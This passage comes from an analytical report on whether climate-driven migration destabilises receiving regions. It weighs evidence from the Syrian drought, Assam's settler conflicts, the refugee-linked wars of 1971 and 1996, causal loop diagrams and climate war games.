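Satellite images of fields are an imperfect measure of migration, though. A relative or new tenant can plant a field after the family that worked it has left, and the images do not show herders who have sold their sheep or labourers who never had land. Few of the Syrian farmers interviewed in Turkey had moved during the worst of the drought, but most were in Turkey because of the war, so they may differ from the families who left Hasakah in 2008. Some still named drought as a reason for moving. Most of the satellite and interview evidence comes from one group of researchers at Lund University in Sweden, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

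### Who protested in 2011

The first protest of the uprising took place in February 2011 in an old commercial district of Damascus, after a policeman assaulted a shopkeeper's son. Mass protests followed in Dara'a in March, after police arrested and tortured boys for writing graffiti against the government. Kelley and colleagues, among others, took Dara'a as evidence for their account because migrants from the northeast had gone there to work on farms.

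Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, interviewed Syrian refugees in Jordan in 2014 and 2015. Interviewees said in only one of 32 interviews that migrants from the northeast had taken part in the early unrest. Others said that the migrants lived in tents outside the town, kept to their work and went home when the trouble began. Peter Gleick, a water researcher whose own article had linked the drought to the war, objected that the sample was small and questioned how she had chosen it. His objection is reasonable, because migrants who went back to Hasakah were unlikely to be in a Jordanian camp three years later.

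The protesters' demands are stronger evidence, because people wrote them down at the time. In March 2011 local leaders in Dara'a gave the president's envoy a list of 13 demands. They wanted officials dismissed, political freedoms, and the return of women teachers who had lost their jobs for wearing the face veil. They also asked for cheaper fuel, an end to new restrictions on land sales, and the removal of companies owned by the president's cousin. None of the demands concerned migrants or drought. The demands about fuel and land suggest a different link between farming and the uprising. The policies that pushed families out of Hasakah also angered people in Dara'a directly, and would have done so even if no migrants had come.

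One statistical study, *Climatic Stress, Internal Migration, and Syrian Civil War Onset* (Ash and Obradovich, 2019), supports a role for migration. It used night-time brightness as a stand-in for population. Places under climatic stress grew dimmer during the drought, which suggests that people left. Protests were more common in places the drought had hit less severely. In Sunni Arab areas, places that had grown brighter between 2005 and 2010 were more likely to see protests, and Ash and Obradovich infer that migrants had added to local grievances.

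Migration would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Most Syrians live in the west, outside the drought zone, so protests would be more common there even if drought had nothing to do with them. Places also get brighter when Iraqi refugees arrive, when babies are born and when the electricity supply improves. Across all areas together, the link between brightness and protest disappeared once Ash and Obradovich controlled for other factors. Crowding may still have made people in some towns angrier, but their result doesn't show that migrants from the northeast caused the crowding.

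### From protest to war

As far as anyone can trace, state violence turned the protests into a war. The government had moved police and soldiers from quiet provincial towns to the cities and Kurdish areas, where it expected trouble. When Dara'a rose up, the government responded from 22 March with more violence than it had used anywhere until then, and protests spread in reaction. Ash and Obradovich note that by late July army defectors had formed the Free Syrian Army and were attacking government forces. Northern Iraq lost an even larger share of its rainfall than northeast Syria in 2007–2009 but had no comparable uprising, while Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had uprisings without a drought like Syria's.

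The war drove more than six million Syrians abroad, and the arrival of some of them in Europe set off the political reaction described earlier. The war also drew in Russia, the United States, Iran and Turkey. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border. A civil war in a fairly poor country can therefore bring nuclear powers close to fighting each other, but Syria is weak evidence that climate migration starts such wars. The drought, the failed harvest of 2008 and some extra migration from the northeast are well established. But there is almost no direct evidence that those migrants helped cause the uprising, and the argument about receiving areas depends on that link.

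Some recent publications still link climate change to the unrest in Syria. López Bremme and Regilme (2025), in *Climate Change, Ecocide, and the Rise of Environmental Refugees*, treat Syria as a state collapse that climate change made worse, though they reject a simple causal chain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Climate Change and Global Conflict* (2026), a summary of an expert discussion, states that the drought worsened existing unrest, and cites Selby and colleagues, who argued that there was no good evidence for this. Eklund (2026), in *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation*, concludes after about a decade of work on Syria that other questions matter more, such as how farmers in dry regions cope with drought and war at once.

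### Assam: the river and the settlers

In Assam, a state in northeast India, the link between migrants and violence is beyond doubt, but it is uncertain how much the environment contributed to the migration.

Muslim peasants from the crowded districts of East Bengal, now Bangladesh, began to settle the Brahmaputra floodplain in Assam in large numbers in the early twentieth century. The British colonial government encouraged them because it wanted the land to produce jute, food and taxes. By 1931 the settlers and their children numbered roughly half a million, and a British census official compared them to an invading army. Partition in 1947 brought Hindu refugees from what had become East Pakistan, and more people fled riots and wars there, up to and including the war of 1971. Others kept coming for land and work.

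Floods and land loss were among the reasons people moved from Bangladesh to Assam. Rivers in Bangladesh wash away farmland every year, and floods in 1974 contributed to a famine. In the 1990s, Thomas Homer-Dixon used Assam as a leading example of environmental scarcity causing violence. The political scientist Ashok Swain argued in 1996 that India had itself caused the migration by opening the Farakka Barrage in 1975, a dam that diverts water from the Ganges and dried out farmland in south-western Bangladesh. But that region borders the Indian state of West Bengal, and Assam's settlers came mostly from further north and east. The largest movements also followed colonial land policy, partition and war, and most of them happened before global warming could have had much effect. Assam is therefore a useful case for studying what happens after migrants arrive, but it is poor evidence on whether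 climate hazards will cause migration.

River erosion also displaces people within Assam. The state government estimates that the Brahmaputra and its tributaries have eroded about 427,000 hectares since 1950, more than 7% of the state. Many of the people who lose land this way are Muslims who descend from the early settlers and live on low islands and riverbanks. When they move to a town or to higher ground, their new neighbours often take them for recent arrivals from Bangladesh, even if they have moved only 30 kilometres within the district where they were born.

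### From a voters' list to a massacre

The crisis began in 1979, when officials revising the voters' list for a by-election in the Mangaldoi constituency upheld objections that tens of thousands of the names belonged to foreigners. The All Assam Students' Union called a strike and demanded that the government find illegal migrants, remove them from the voters' lists and deport them. Assamese speakers feared that they would lose control of their state, as the indigenous people of neighbouring Tripura had lost control of theirs after Bengali Hindus arrived there. For six years the movement organised strikes and boycotts and at times blocked the flow of Assam's oil to the rest of India. The central government repeatedly suspended the state's elected government and ruled directly.

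In February 1983 Indira Gandhi's government held a state election using the disputed 1979 voter list. The movement called a boycott, and only about a third of voters cast ballots. Thousands of people died in the violence around the vote. The worst attack came on 18 February near Nellie, where crowds with machetes, spears and a few guns surrounded more than a dozen villages of Muslims of East Bengali origin. They killed around 2,000 people by official counts and perhaps more than 3,000, many of them women and children who could not run fast enough.

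Many attackers were Tiwa, members of an indigenous community that had been losing land to settlers for decades. The sociologist Makiko Kimura, who later interviewed both sides, found that rumours, grievances over land and the villagers' decision to vote all played a part. Competition for land explains why the Tiwa resented their neighbours, but it had gone on for a generation, and they attacked that week because of the election. The government had sent large numbers of police and soldiers to protect the polls, but the villages got no protection, even though a local police officer had warned three days earlier that armed men were gathering. No court has convicted anyone for the killings.

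### The Assam Accord and the citizens' register

Rajiv Gandhi's government and the movement's leaders signed the Assam Accord on 15 August 1985. Under the accord, migrants who had come before 1966 would become citizens, those who came between 1966 and 24 March 1971 would lose the vote for ten years, and later arrivals would have to leave. The student leaders formed a party and won the state election that December. This peaceful move from protest to government is some evidence that a democracy can absorb such a crisis. But the United Liberation Front of Asom, a separatist group founded in 1979, fought an insurgency for decades, and part of it has never made peace.

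The state carried out few of the expulsions it had promised. A 1983 law that applied only to Assam required the accuser to prove that someone was a foreigner, and by 2000 it had led to the removal of only about 1,500 people. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2005. Violence also returned, and in 2012 fighting between Bodos, another indigenous group, and Muslims killed about a hundred people and displaced some 400,000.

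The court later ordered an update of the National Register of Citizens, which required every resident to prove that they or an ancestor had lived in Assam before the 1971 cut-off, or elsewhere in India. About 33 million people applied, and the final list of August 2019 left out 1.9 million. Many of these were probably citizens who had lost their papers, sometimes to the river, or whose names clerks had spelled inconsistently. Even with them included, the total was far below the five million illegal migrants that a government minister had claimed for Assam in 2004, a figure he soon withdrew. The list displeased the state's Hindu nationalist government because it excluded many Hindus. In December 2019 India passed a law offering citizenship to non-Muslim refugees from Bangladesh and two other countries. Protesters in Assam opposed the law because they objected to migrants of any religion, and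 five people died in the protests.

At the start of 2026 the register still had no legal force, because the central government had not formally issued it. The people it left out could not appeal or be sure of their citizenship. The Supreme Court upheld the 1971 cut-off in October 2024. Since 2025 the state has used a 1950 law that lets district officials order expulsions without going through the special tribunals that normally decide who is a foreigner, and Indian forces have pushed people across the border into Bangladesh. Human Rights Watch reported that some of those expelled in 2025 were Indian citizens.

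### What the two governments did

Migration alone did not cause the crisis in either Syria or Assam. Assam had taken in settlers for seventy years before the agitation, with much resentment but no violence on the scale of 1983. The state turned their presence into a crisis by leaving their legal status unsettled, counting them as voters, and holding an election on a list that much of the population thought was fraudulent. Because opponents boycotted the election, voting showed which side a villager was on, and the state failed to protect those who voted.

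In Syria, the government damaged farming in the northeast through its own policies, reacted slowly to the drought and later found it convenient to blame climate change, a global problem, for the result. But the migrants never became a political issue in themselves. Those from Hasakah were citizens, nobody questioned their right to live in Dara'a, and Syria had no free elections that their numbers could decide. Assad's government responded with gunfire to demands about corruption, police abuse and fuel prices, and it would probably have faced an uprising even if nobody had migrated from the northeast.

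Internal climate migrants are usually citizens of the country they move within, as the Syrians were, which should make a crisis like Assam's less likely. But citizenship protects them only if the state recognizes it. This protection is weakest for people who look or sound foreign and cannot prove their citizenship, and a flood can destroy a family's documents along with its land.

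## Case histories of refugee movements that led to war: 1971 and 1996

The violence over settlers in Assam stayed within India. An influx that leads to war between states is more worrying for global catastrophic risk, because such a war can draw in countries with nuclear weapons. Refugee movements helped start at least two wars between states in the late twentieth century, between India and Pakistan in 1971 and between Rwanda and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) in 1996.

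In both cases people fled political violence, not climate hazards. A cyclone devastated East Pakistan in 1970, but the mass flight began four months later, when the army attacked civilians. The cases are therefore evidence of how an influx of refugees can affect relations between states, whatever its cause, but not of how many people climate change will displace.

### A cyclone, an election and a crackdown

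In 1970 Pakistan had two parts, separated by India. Most Pakistanis lived in the eastern part, now Bangladesh, but West Pakistanis dominated the army and the civil service, and income per person was about a third lower in the east. On 12 November 1970 the Bhola cyclone struck the eastern coast and killed roughly 350,000 people. The military government was slow to help. Eric Griffel, an American aid official, recalled that planes came from all over the world but nothing came from West Pakistan for the first three days.

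Less than four weeks after the cyclone, Pakistan held its first free national election. The government had planned it for October but postponed it because of summer floods, so without those floods people would have voted before the cyclone. The Awami League, which wanted self-government for the east, won 160 of the 162 eastern seats, enough for a majority in the national parliament.

Mehmood and Mobarak (2025) tested whether the cyclone had helped turn discontent into rebellion. They used satellite images to estimate wind strength in each district, then compared this with voting records and the birthplaces of some 206,000 guerrilla fighters. The places that were hit hardest and received very little relief voted more heavily for the Awami League and later produced more fighters. In *How Climate Shocks Produce Armed Rebellion*, Mehmood and Mobarak (2026) estimate that exposure to the cyclone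 added 48,613 insurgents, nearly a quarter of the total.

This comparison is between places within East Pakistan, so it can't show whether the country would have split without the cyclone. *The Final Straw*, by Islam, Chatterjee and Basar, treats the storm as the trigger. The economist Rehman Sobhan, who helped to shape the Awami League's programme, thought it only dramatised an outcome that was already inevitable. Sobhan is probably right about the election, since the League won 160 of 162 seats and could have won with fewer votes. The cyclone may have had a larger effect on the fighting. Either way, it did its political damage by discrediting the government of the country it struck, not through the arrival of migrants.

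Pakistan's generals refused to hand over power. On the night of 25 March 1971 the army began killing Awami League supporters, students and Hindus, and the Bengali leadership declared independence.

### Ten million people in nine months

Nearly a million refugees reached India within a month, and by the end of May more than 100,000 were arriving every day. According to UNHCR, India counted 9.9 million on 1 December, of whom 6.8 million lived in 825 camps and the rest with relatives or other hosts. Pakistan admitted only that "over two million" had left, according to a United Nations study. India had reasons to exaggerate, but UNHCR reported that an average of 210,000 people a day returned in January 1972, or about 6.5 million over the month, far more than Pakistan's figure allows.

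The table compares India's count in the four states most affected with their populations in the 1971 census.

| State | Refugees (millions) | Residents (millions) | Refugees per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal | 7.24 | 44.3 | 16 |
| Tripura | 1.38 | 1.56 | 89 |
| Meghalaya | 0.67 | 1.01 | 66 |
| Assam | 0.35 | 14.6 | 2 |

The refugees amounted to less than 2% of India's population, but in Tripura there were almost as many refugees as residents. The World Bank expected them to cost India about $700 million by March 1972, but foreign governments had pledged only $70 million by late June. Cholera spread through the camps, with more than 46,000 cases by the end of September. Songramer Notebook's *Tens of Thousands Pakistani Refugees Enter India Daily* reproduces a press report from May in which Indira Gandhi called the influx a "heavy and crushing burden" and warned that some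 people might use it to stir up communal violence. Most of the refugees were Hindus, which her government played down for fear of revenge attacks on Indian Muslims. The government also feared that Maoist insurgents in West Bengal would recruit in the camps.

Little of this happened. India had no wave of riots over the refugees, and Gandhi's party won most of the state elections held in March 1972. An influx can therefore lead to war without first destabilising the receiving country, a route the four-step argument leaves out.

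### Refugees and India's other motives

India called the refugees "evacuees" and insisted that they go home within six months. UNHCR describes India's two basic aims as the return of all the refugees and the transfer of power in East Pakistan to the Awami League. The refugees, especially the Hindus, would not go back to live under the army that had driven them out, so the first aim more or less required the second.

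But India had fought Pakistan in 1947–48 and 1965, and had wanted to weaken it long before 1971. Within days of the crackdown, K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, argued publicly that Pakistan's break-up was in India's interest and that such an opportunity would never come again. The timing also suggests that the refugees were not India's only motive. India's leaders considered invading in April, when at most a million refugees had arrived. General Sam Manekshaw, the army chief, replied that he needed six or seven months to prepare. By then India was sheltering a Bangladeshi government-in-exile and training its fighters.

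Myard (2010), in *Sadruddin Aga Khan and the 1971 East Pakistani Crisis*, calls the refugees "alternately cause, pretext and occasion for the war". Earlier influxes had not been enough to cause a war. In 1950 more than a million Hindus fled from East Pakistan to India after massacres, and some Indian politicians called for war, but the two prime ministers signed an agreement to protect minorities instead. Hundreds of thousands more came in 1964, and India did not go to war over them. In 1971 there were many more refugees, and India also had allies among the rebels and a new treaty with the Soviet Union that made Chinese intervention less likely. India would probably have armed the rebels even without the refugees, but the refugees made it too expensive to wait out a long guerrilla war and gave India a justification for invading that other countries could understand.

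Indian troops were already crossing the border in November. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India invaded in force, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December. More than nine million refugees had gone home by the end of February.

Estimates of deaths in the conflict range from 26,000, which a Pakistani inquiry accepted, to three million, the Bangladeshi government's figure. A 2008 study in the *BMJ* estimated about 269,000 violent deaths, based on surveys that asked people how their brothers and sisters had died.

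### The American and Soviet fleets

The war divided the great powers along Cold War lines. The United States was using Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, as an intermediary with China, whose support it wanted against the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger saw India as a "Soviet stooge", according to the National Security Archive (2005).

*Revisiting the 1971 ‘USS Enterprise Incident’* (Mishra, 2015) reconstructs what Nixon and Kissinger did. On 9 December Nixon ordered a naval force from the waters off Vietnam towards the Bay of Bengal, including the nuclear-powered aircraft carrier *Enterprise*, a ship carrying marines and a nuclear-powered submarine. The next day Kissinger asked China's ambassador to the UN for Chinese troop movements on India's northern border. The US State Department's Office of the Historian records that the administration also promised to protect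 China from the Soviet Union if China acted against India. By 12 December Nixon had concluded that China would not act, and he told Kissinger to warn the Soviet government that a major war involving both superpowers was becoming more likely.

The *Enterprise* reached the Indian Ocean on 15 December, a day before the surrender. The Soviet navy held back three ships that had been on their way home and sent two more groups, which arrived on 18 and 26 December. They shadowed the American force until it left on 8 January.

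Nixon said in a 1985 interview that he had considered using nuclear weapons if China had intervened and the Soviet Union had then attacked China. Neither happened. By 12 December India had told the Soviet government that it would not expand the war in the west, and the American force never fought. The chance of a nuclear war in those two weeks was therefore probably small, but American leaders were encouraging China, another nuclear power, to join a regional war and were considering what they would do if the Soviet Union responded.

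After Pakistan's defeat in 1971, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto replaced Yahya Khan and launched the country's nuclear weapons programme in January 1972. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974. Both countries might have developed nuclear weapons anyway, because of their rivalry with each other and India's rivalry with China, but the war gave Pakistan a strong reason to hurry.

### Rwanda's exiles in Zaire

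In 1971 the country that received refugees invaded the country they had left. In 1996 it was the other way round.

Tutsi refugees fled Rwanda between 1959 and 1963, and for three decades its Hutu-led governments did not let them return. Some of the refugees in Uganda joined the rebel army that took power there in 1986, then formed the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) and invaded Rwanda in 1990. In 1994 Hutu extremists seized power and organised a genocide that killed about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi. The RPF defeated them within months, and over two million Hutu fled.

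Many of the refugees feared revenge, but according to UNHCR's history of the crisis, the collapsing regime also drove people out deliberately, to empty the country and use them as a human shield. By the end of August 1994, about 1.2 million Rwandans were in Zaire, most of them in a few vast camps near the border town of Goma, where cholera and other diseases killed tens of thousands. The former regime's officers and the militias that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps. They organized the camps by Rwanda's old administrative districts, ran shops, and taxed refugees who worked for aid agencies. They had also brought most of the money from Rwanda's central bank. *The Use and Abuse of Refugees in Zaire* adds that they recruited refugees into their army and took a share of the relief supplies.

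UNHCR had no power to disarm anyone. In August 1994 its head, Sadako Ogata, asked the UN to disarm the soldiers and move them away from the border, but no government would send troops. The agency eventually paid for 1,500 of Zaire's presidential guards, who kept order fairly well until corruption and political infighting undermined them.

Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, had little interest in solving the problem. The refugees made him important to Western governments again, and the exiled army was a useful ally in the eastern provinces, which he barely controlled. He supported its rearmament, and from early 1995 it raided Rwanda from the camps. The army's arrival also worsened an older conflict over people of Rwandan descent in Zaire. The government had stripped thousands of them of their citizenship in 1981, and local groups had fought over their status in 1993. The exiles joined attacks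 on Zairean Tutsi, and by early 1996 about 37,000 Tutsi had fled to Rwanda.

### The invasion and the wider wars

In the autumn of 1996 Rwanda backed a rebellion by Zairean Tutsi and sent its own soldiers across the border. The rebels and soldiers attacked the camps from south to north, and hundreds of thousands of refugees walked back to Rwanda in November. Others fled west into the forest, where the rebels and Rwandan troops killed many of them. Mobutu fell in May 1997, and the rebel leader Laurent-Désiré Kabila became president.

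In the summer of 1998 Kabila ordered his Rwandan allies to leave. Rwanda and Uganda invaded in support of a new rebellion, and Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent troops to defend Kabila. The war lasted until 2003.

The camps gave Rwanda a genuine reason to attack, because the army based in them was trying to retake the country. But the war that followed also had other causes. Zaire's state was close to collapse before the refugees came, Uganda and Angola had their own enemies based there, and the occupying armies profited from Congolese minerals. Closing the camps did not end the fighting at once, because insurgents returned to Rwanda among the refugees. Their war in the northwest displaced half a million people or more, according to the U.S. Committee for Refugees' *World Refugee Survey 2000* (2000). By 2000 Rwanda's operations in Congo had pushed the insurgents away from its border, so the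 invasion worked from the Rwandan government's point of view.

Tanzania took in about 580,000 Rwandans in the same crisis, and Rwanda did not invade it. UNHCR reports that Tanzania was the only host where the authorities managed to disarm the exiles and gain some control over the camps. The comparison with Zaire isn't perfect, because the defeated army had gone mainly there and Tanzania had a far stronger state. Tanzania also ended the refugees' stay harshly, sending troops in December 1996 to turn them back towards Rwanda.

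### Counting the Congolese dead

Many estimates put the number of refugees who died in Zaire in 1996 and 1997 at around 200,000, including those who died of hunger or disease in the forest. The exact figure is unknown, partly because no one knew how many refugees had been in the camps. A UN investigation published in 2010 concluded that attackers had killed tens of thousands, and that a court might find some of the attacks to be genocide. Rwanda rejected the report.

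For the war that began in 1998, the best-known figure is 5.4 million deaths by April 2007, from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation. Its researchers surveyed households about recent deaths and estimated the excess:

$$D = (m - m_0)\,N\,t$$

Here *m* is the measured monthly death rate, *m*₀ is the rate expected without war, *N* is the population and *t* is the number of months. Disease and hunger, not violence, caused most of the excess deaths.

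The result depends heavily on the peacetime death rate, *m*₀, which nobody had measured in Congo. The researchers used the average for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 deaths per thousand people a month. Their last survey found a rate of 2.2. If the true peacetime rate was 2.0, because Congo was already poorer than its neighbours, the excess falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the estimated number of excess deaths falls by more than two-thirds. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, made this criticism in 2010 and cut the estimate for 2001 to 2007 from 2.8 million to about 0.9 million. Two Belgian demographers, using census and voter registration data, estimated only about 200,000 excess deaths between 1998 and 2004.

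The highest of these estimates, 5.4 million deaths, is less than 1% of the 820 million that would be 10% of humanity. Nine African states fought in or over Congo at some point, but this did not bring the world close to a loss of that size, mainly because none of them had nuclear weapons and no great power joined in.

### Large arrivals without war

Like the Syrian drought, the influxes of 1971 and 1996 are well studied because wars followed them. Correcting for this selection bias requires looking at large influxes regardless of what followed. Countries that have hosted about a million refugees or more since 1970 include India, Zaire, Pakistan, Iran, Sudan, Malawi, Syria, Lebanon, Turkey, Uganda, Chad, Bangladesh, Colombia, Peru, Germany and Poland. Of these sixteen, only India and Zaire fought a full-scale war in which the refugees were a major cause, and Turkey is a partial third case.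 The list is rough and incomplete, but most of the missing cases are probably peaceful, so a complete list would probably show a lower share.

Three recent cases are the most useful for comparison. The figures are approximate peaks or recent totals.

| Influx | People (millions) | Share of host population | Armed exiles | Status offered | Fighting between host and home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
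| East Pakistanis in India | 9.9 | 2% | Yes, trained by India | Temporary, with return required | War |
| Rwandans in Zaire | 1.2 | 3% | Yes, in control of the camps | Camps near the border | War |
| Syrians in Turkey | 3.7 | 4% | Yes, backed by Turkey | Temporary protection | Limited offensives |
| Venezuelans in Colombia | 2.8 | 5% | A few dozen | Ten-year permits | None |
| Ukrainians in the EU | 4.3 | 1% | No | Immediate right to live and work | None |

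Size does not explain the difference, since Colombia and Turkey took in more people relative to their populations than India or Zaire did.

Turkey took in Syrian refugees but did not stay fully at peace. It hosted the leaders of the Free Syrian Army and sent troops into northern Syria several times from 2016. In 2019 President Erdoğan proposed settling a million or more refugees in a Turkish-controlled zone there. In early 2020 Turkish and Syrian government forces fought each other directly, and 34 Turkish soldiers died in one attack. Turkey's main aim was to drive Kurdish forces from the border, but it also wanted to prevent another influx and send refugees home, much as India did in 1971.

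Hostility between the sending and receiving countries does not always lead to war. Colombia and Venezuela broke off relations in 2019, and Colombian guerrillas sheltered in Venezuela. In 2020 a few dozen Venezuelan exiles who had trained in Colombia tried to land in Venezuela and overthrow President Nicolás Maduro, and his forces killed or captured most of them. Colombia did not build up an exile army or try to force Venezuelan migrants home, and in 2021 it offered them ten-year permits to live and work. The United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026 and captured Maduro. Donald Trump had often complained about Venezuelan migrants, but his government justified the attack mainly as a response to drug trafficking.

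The amount of aid also does not neatly separate the refugee movements that led to war from those that did not. The EU spent billions of euros on refugees in Turkey and supported Ukrainians generously, but foreign donors also spent heavily on the Goma camps, where the exiled army took a share of the aid. Who controls the aid seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

Ukrainians arrived in the EU under the most favourable conditions. They could immediately work and use schools and hospitals, and Ukraine barred most men of fighting age from leaving, so the adults who came were mostly women. Poland and other host countries send weapons to Ukraine because Russia invaded it, and they would have reason to do so even if no refugees had come.

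The violent cases differ most consistently from the peaceful ones in having organised armed exiles whom the host state backs or cannot control. Such exiles do not always lead to war. In the 1980s Afghan rebels kept tanks and artillery in refugee villages in Pakistan, but the Soviet Union never invaded the country, probably because Pakistan was an American ally. Legal status may also matter, because a government that lets refugees settle has less need to change the regime they fled. But five cases are too few to separate these factors, and governments that expect trouble may refuse to let refugees settle.

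There is some statistical evidence that the danger extends beyond famous cases. The political scientist Idean Salehyan reported in 2008 that refugee flows between two countries make military disputes between them more likely. He counted threats and border skirmishes as disputes, so his finding does not show that refugee flows often lead to war.

Climate migrants will rarely bring an exile army, and a host government could not make them return by overthrowing their home government, because a new government would not restore the rainfall. The risk of war would be higher where a host blamed its neighbour for the migration, for example because the neighbour had dammed a shared river.

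## Systems maps, war games and scenarios linking instability to other catastrophes

No crisis in a receiving country, including those of 1971 and 1996, has led to a global catastrophe, so researchers have no cases to count when they ask whether one could. They rely on diagrams of how one harm could cause another, war games and written scenarios. These methods can reveal routes to disaster that nobody had considered and can help to show which links have supporting evidence, but they cannot show how likely a route is.

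### A diagram built from 41 studies

A causal loop diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting variable forms a loop. For example, higher food prices can cause unrest (plus), unrest can shrink the harvest (minus), and a smaller harvest raises food prices (minus). The two minuses cancel out, so the loop reinforces the original rise in prices. A loop with an odd number of minuses would dampen the original change.

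Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, built such a diagram for climate change, food insecurity and the collapse of societies. They went through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that analysed data from 1990 onwards: 20 on conflict, 12 on emigration and 9 on starvation. They drew a diagram for each study, with roughly 950 variables and 1,150 links in all, then merged these into a single diagram with 39 variables, 105 links and about 32,000 loops.

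An arrow in the merged diagram is thicker if more studies examined that link, so a thick arrow can stand for a weak effect. Where studies disagreed about a link, Richards and colleagues adopted the version with the most support. They searched only for work on food, so links that have little to do with food look thin or are missing.

Emigration appears in the diagram mainly as a loss to the country that people leave. Richards and colleagues count it, along with starvation and deaths in conflict, as a sign that the society there may be collapsing. They also say that mass emigration can strain food supplies, natural resources and services in receiving countries, and that the resulting tensions can fuel conflict. The claim that arrivals destabilise a place is disputed, and a plus sign in the diagram does not show how mixed the evidence is.

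Richards and colleagues found no study that linked starvation, conflict or emigration to collapse. They had expected this, because no society since 1990 has collapsed by their definition, which they take from ancient history. The last arrow in the diagram is therefore based on cases such as the Classic Maya, who had no world food market to buy from and no nuclear weapons.

### A spiral of ecosystems, food and politics

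In a 2021 paper, Simon Beard, Lauren Holt and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that nobody had yet described a credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They proposed one, which they called a "global systems death spiral". In their account, climate change damages ecosystems, so farmers lose pollinators and fertile soil. The resulting food shortages contribute to conflict and state failure. When governments break down, nobody enforces property rights or protects forests and fisheries, so ecosystems deteriorate further and the cycle repeats.

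The link from political breakdown back to ecosystems is the least familiar. Beard and colleagues support it with research that found even moderate instability to be a major driver of biodiversity loss. Displacement plays a small part in their account. They list it beside inequality as one of the ways climate change puts political systems under stress, and the spiral could happen without displacement.

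Whether a loop like this really spirals depends on how much of a shock survives one trip around it. If the share that survives is *g*, an initial harm of size *s* grows to

$$s\,(1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots) = \frac{s}{1-g} \quad \text{for } g < 1$$

With *g* at 0.2, the loop adds a quarter to the original harm. At 0.9 it multiplies the harm by ten, and at 1 or more the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Neither Beard's group nor Richards and colleagues estimate the strength of the links, so nobody knows the value of *g*.

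There are reasons to think it is well below 1 at present. World cereal yields have roughly doubled since 1980 despite warming, and most governments that face a bad harvest can import food. Beard and colleagues are more worried about a sudden shock to several farming regions at once, which governments could make worse by banning exports. The risk of such a shock rises steeply with temperature. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the four leading maize regions have a 7% chance of losing more than a tenth of their production in any year at 2°C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4°C.

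### Risk cascades and a map of hot, fragile states

Luke Kemp worked on both papers, so they are not independent. *Climate Endgame* covers more than the food spiral. Besides killing people directly, climate change might trigger other catastrophes such as war, cause several systems to fail together, or leave humanity less able to recover from something else. Kemp and colleagues expect failure to begin in one region and spread upwards, as the argument about receiving areas also requires. However, they mention migration only in passing. The "four horsemen" they expect to cause most of the deaths are famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other vectors.

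Kemp and colleagues mapped the areas where the average yearly temperature would exceed 29°C around 2070 in two high-emissions scenarios. The map also shows each country's score on the 2021 Fragile States Index, the capitals of states with nuclear weapons, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The researchers call the overlap between heat and fragility striking, and warn of a "belt of instability" if fragile states do not become more stable.

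That condition matters a great deal, because the map combines the climate of 2070 with the politics of 2021. China was in the Cultural Revolution in 1971, and a map that assumed it would be as turbulent fifty years later would have been badly wrong. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the index is a rough proxy. The map also shows only where heat and weak government may coincide, while the argument about receiving areas concerns the places people go when they leave.

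### Four war games in Delhi

The UK Foreign Office commissioned *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (King, Schrag and colleagues, 2015) to consider dangers that climate models leave out. King and colleagues commissioned a war game from the CNA Corporation, whose military advisers had popularised the phrase "threat multiplier". *Proceedings and Observations from a Climate Risk Event* (Schkoda, Cuan and McGrady, 2015) describes how the game worked.

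Twenty-four scientists, diplomats, security experts and retired officers played four games at the same time in Delhi in March 2015. In each, six players represented China, the European Union, India, Russia, the United States and Southwest Asia. Each turn covered ten years, and a game could run from 2015 to 2115. Players had to secure enough food and energy, pay for their armed forces, and decide how much to spend on cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. Their choices changed the temperature, sea level and rainfall in later turns.

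| Game | Players' background | How the players behaved | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | Most cut emissions and helped unstable regions, while Russia built up its army | The United States began it, and Russia and Southwest Asia objected |
| 2 | Military | Most put their own country first until climate shocks hit several regions at once | The EU proposed it, and all the players agreed and paid |
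| 3 | Diplomacy | Some restricted food and fuel exports, an arms race began, and Southwest Asia threatened to invade North Africa | Not used |
| 4 | Military | China hoarded food, an arms race began, and the EU gave up on aid and turned against migrants | Not used |

The game's rules made migration destabilising. A region that could not meet its needs fell into unrest, which could produce migrants, terrorists or insurgents. When migrants arrived in a player's region, that player's costs and unrest went up. The games provide no evidence that arrivals cause disorder, because the designers had assumed it.

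The players' reactions are more informative, because no rule required them. About midway through many games, players representing rich countries grew tired of failing states and migrants, cut aid and turned inward. King and colleagues report that at least one major developed country reduced its assistance in every game. A. N. M. Muniruzzaman, a retired Bangladeshi general who took part, had expected worsening conditions to make players more inclusive, according to *More Than Science*, an organiser's account of the exercise.

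The players also avoided major conflict between the great powers, though Schkoda and colleagues observed skirmishes and competition over less developed regions. Beard and colleagues summarise the exercise as finding that climate change is expected to increase international conflict, which makes the games sound more alarming than they were.

Four games is a small sample, and the scientists may have cooperated more than the soldiers because of who they were. Players who know it is only a game may also take more risks, or fewer, than a head of government would. The organiser writes that such an exercise "does not prove anything" and is useful mainly for the ideas it gives participants. *More Than Science* repeats a description of this one as probably the first global climate war game, but *Climate Change War Game* (2009) reports on an earlier one run by the Center for a New American Security,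 a Washington think tank. In that game too, mass migration was named as a challenge with a high risk of conflict, and the players failed to agree a deal between China, India and the United States on emissions and aid.

Four routes from instability to global catastrophe recur in this work: nuclear war, epidemics, solar geoengineering and the loss of international cooperation. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

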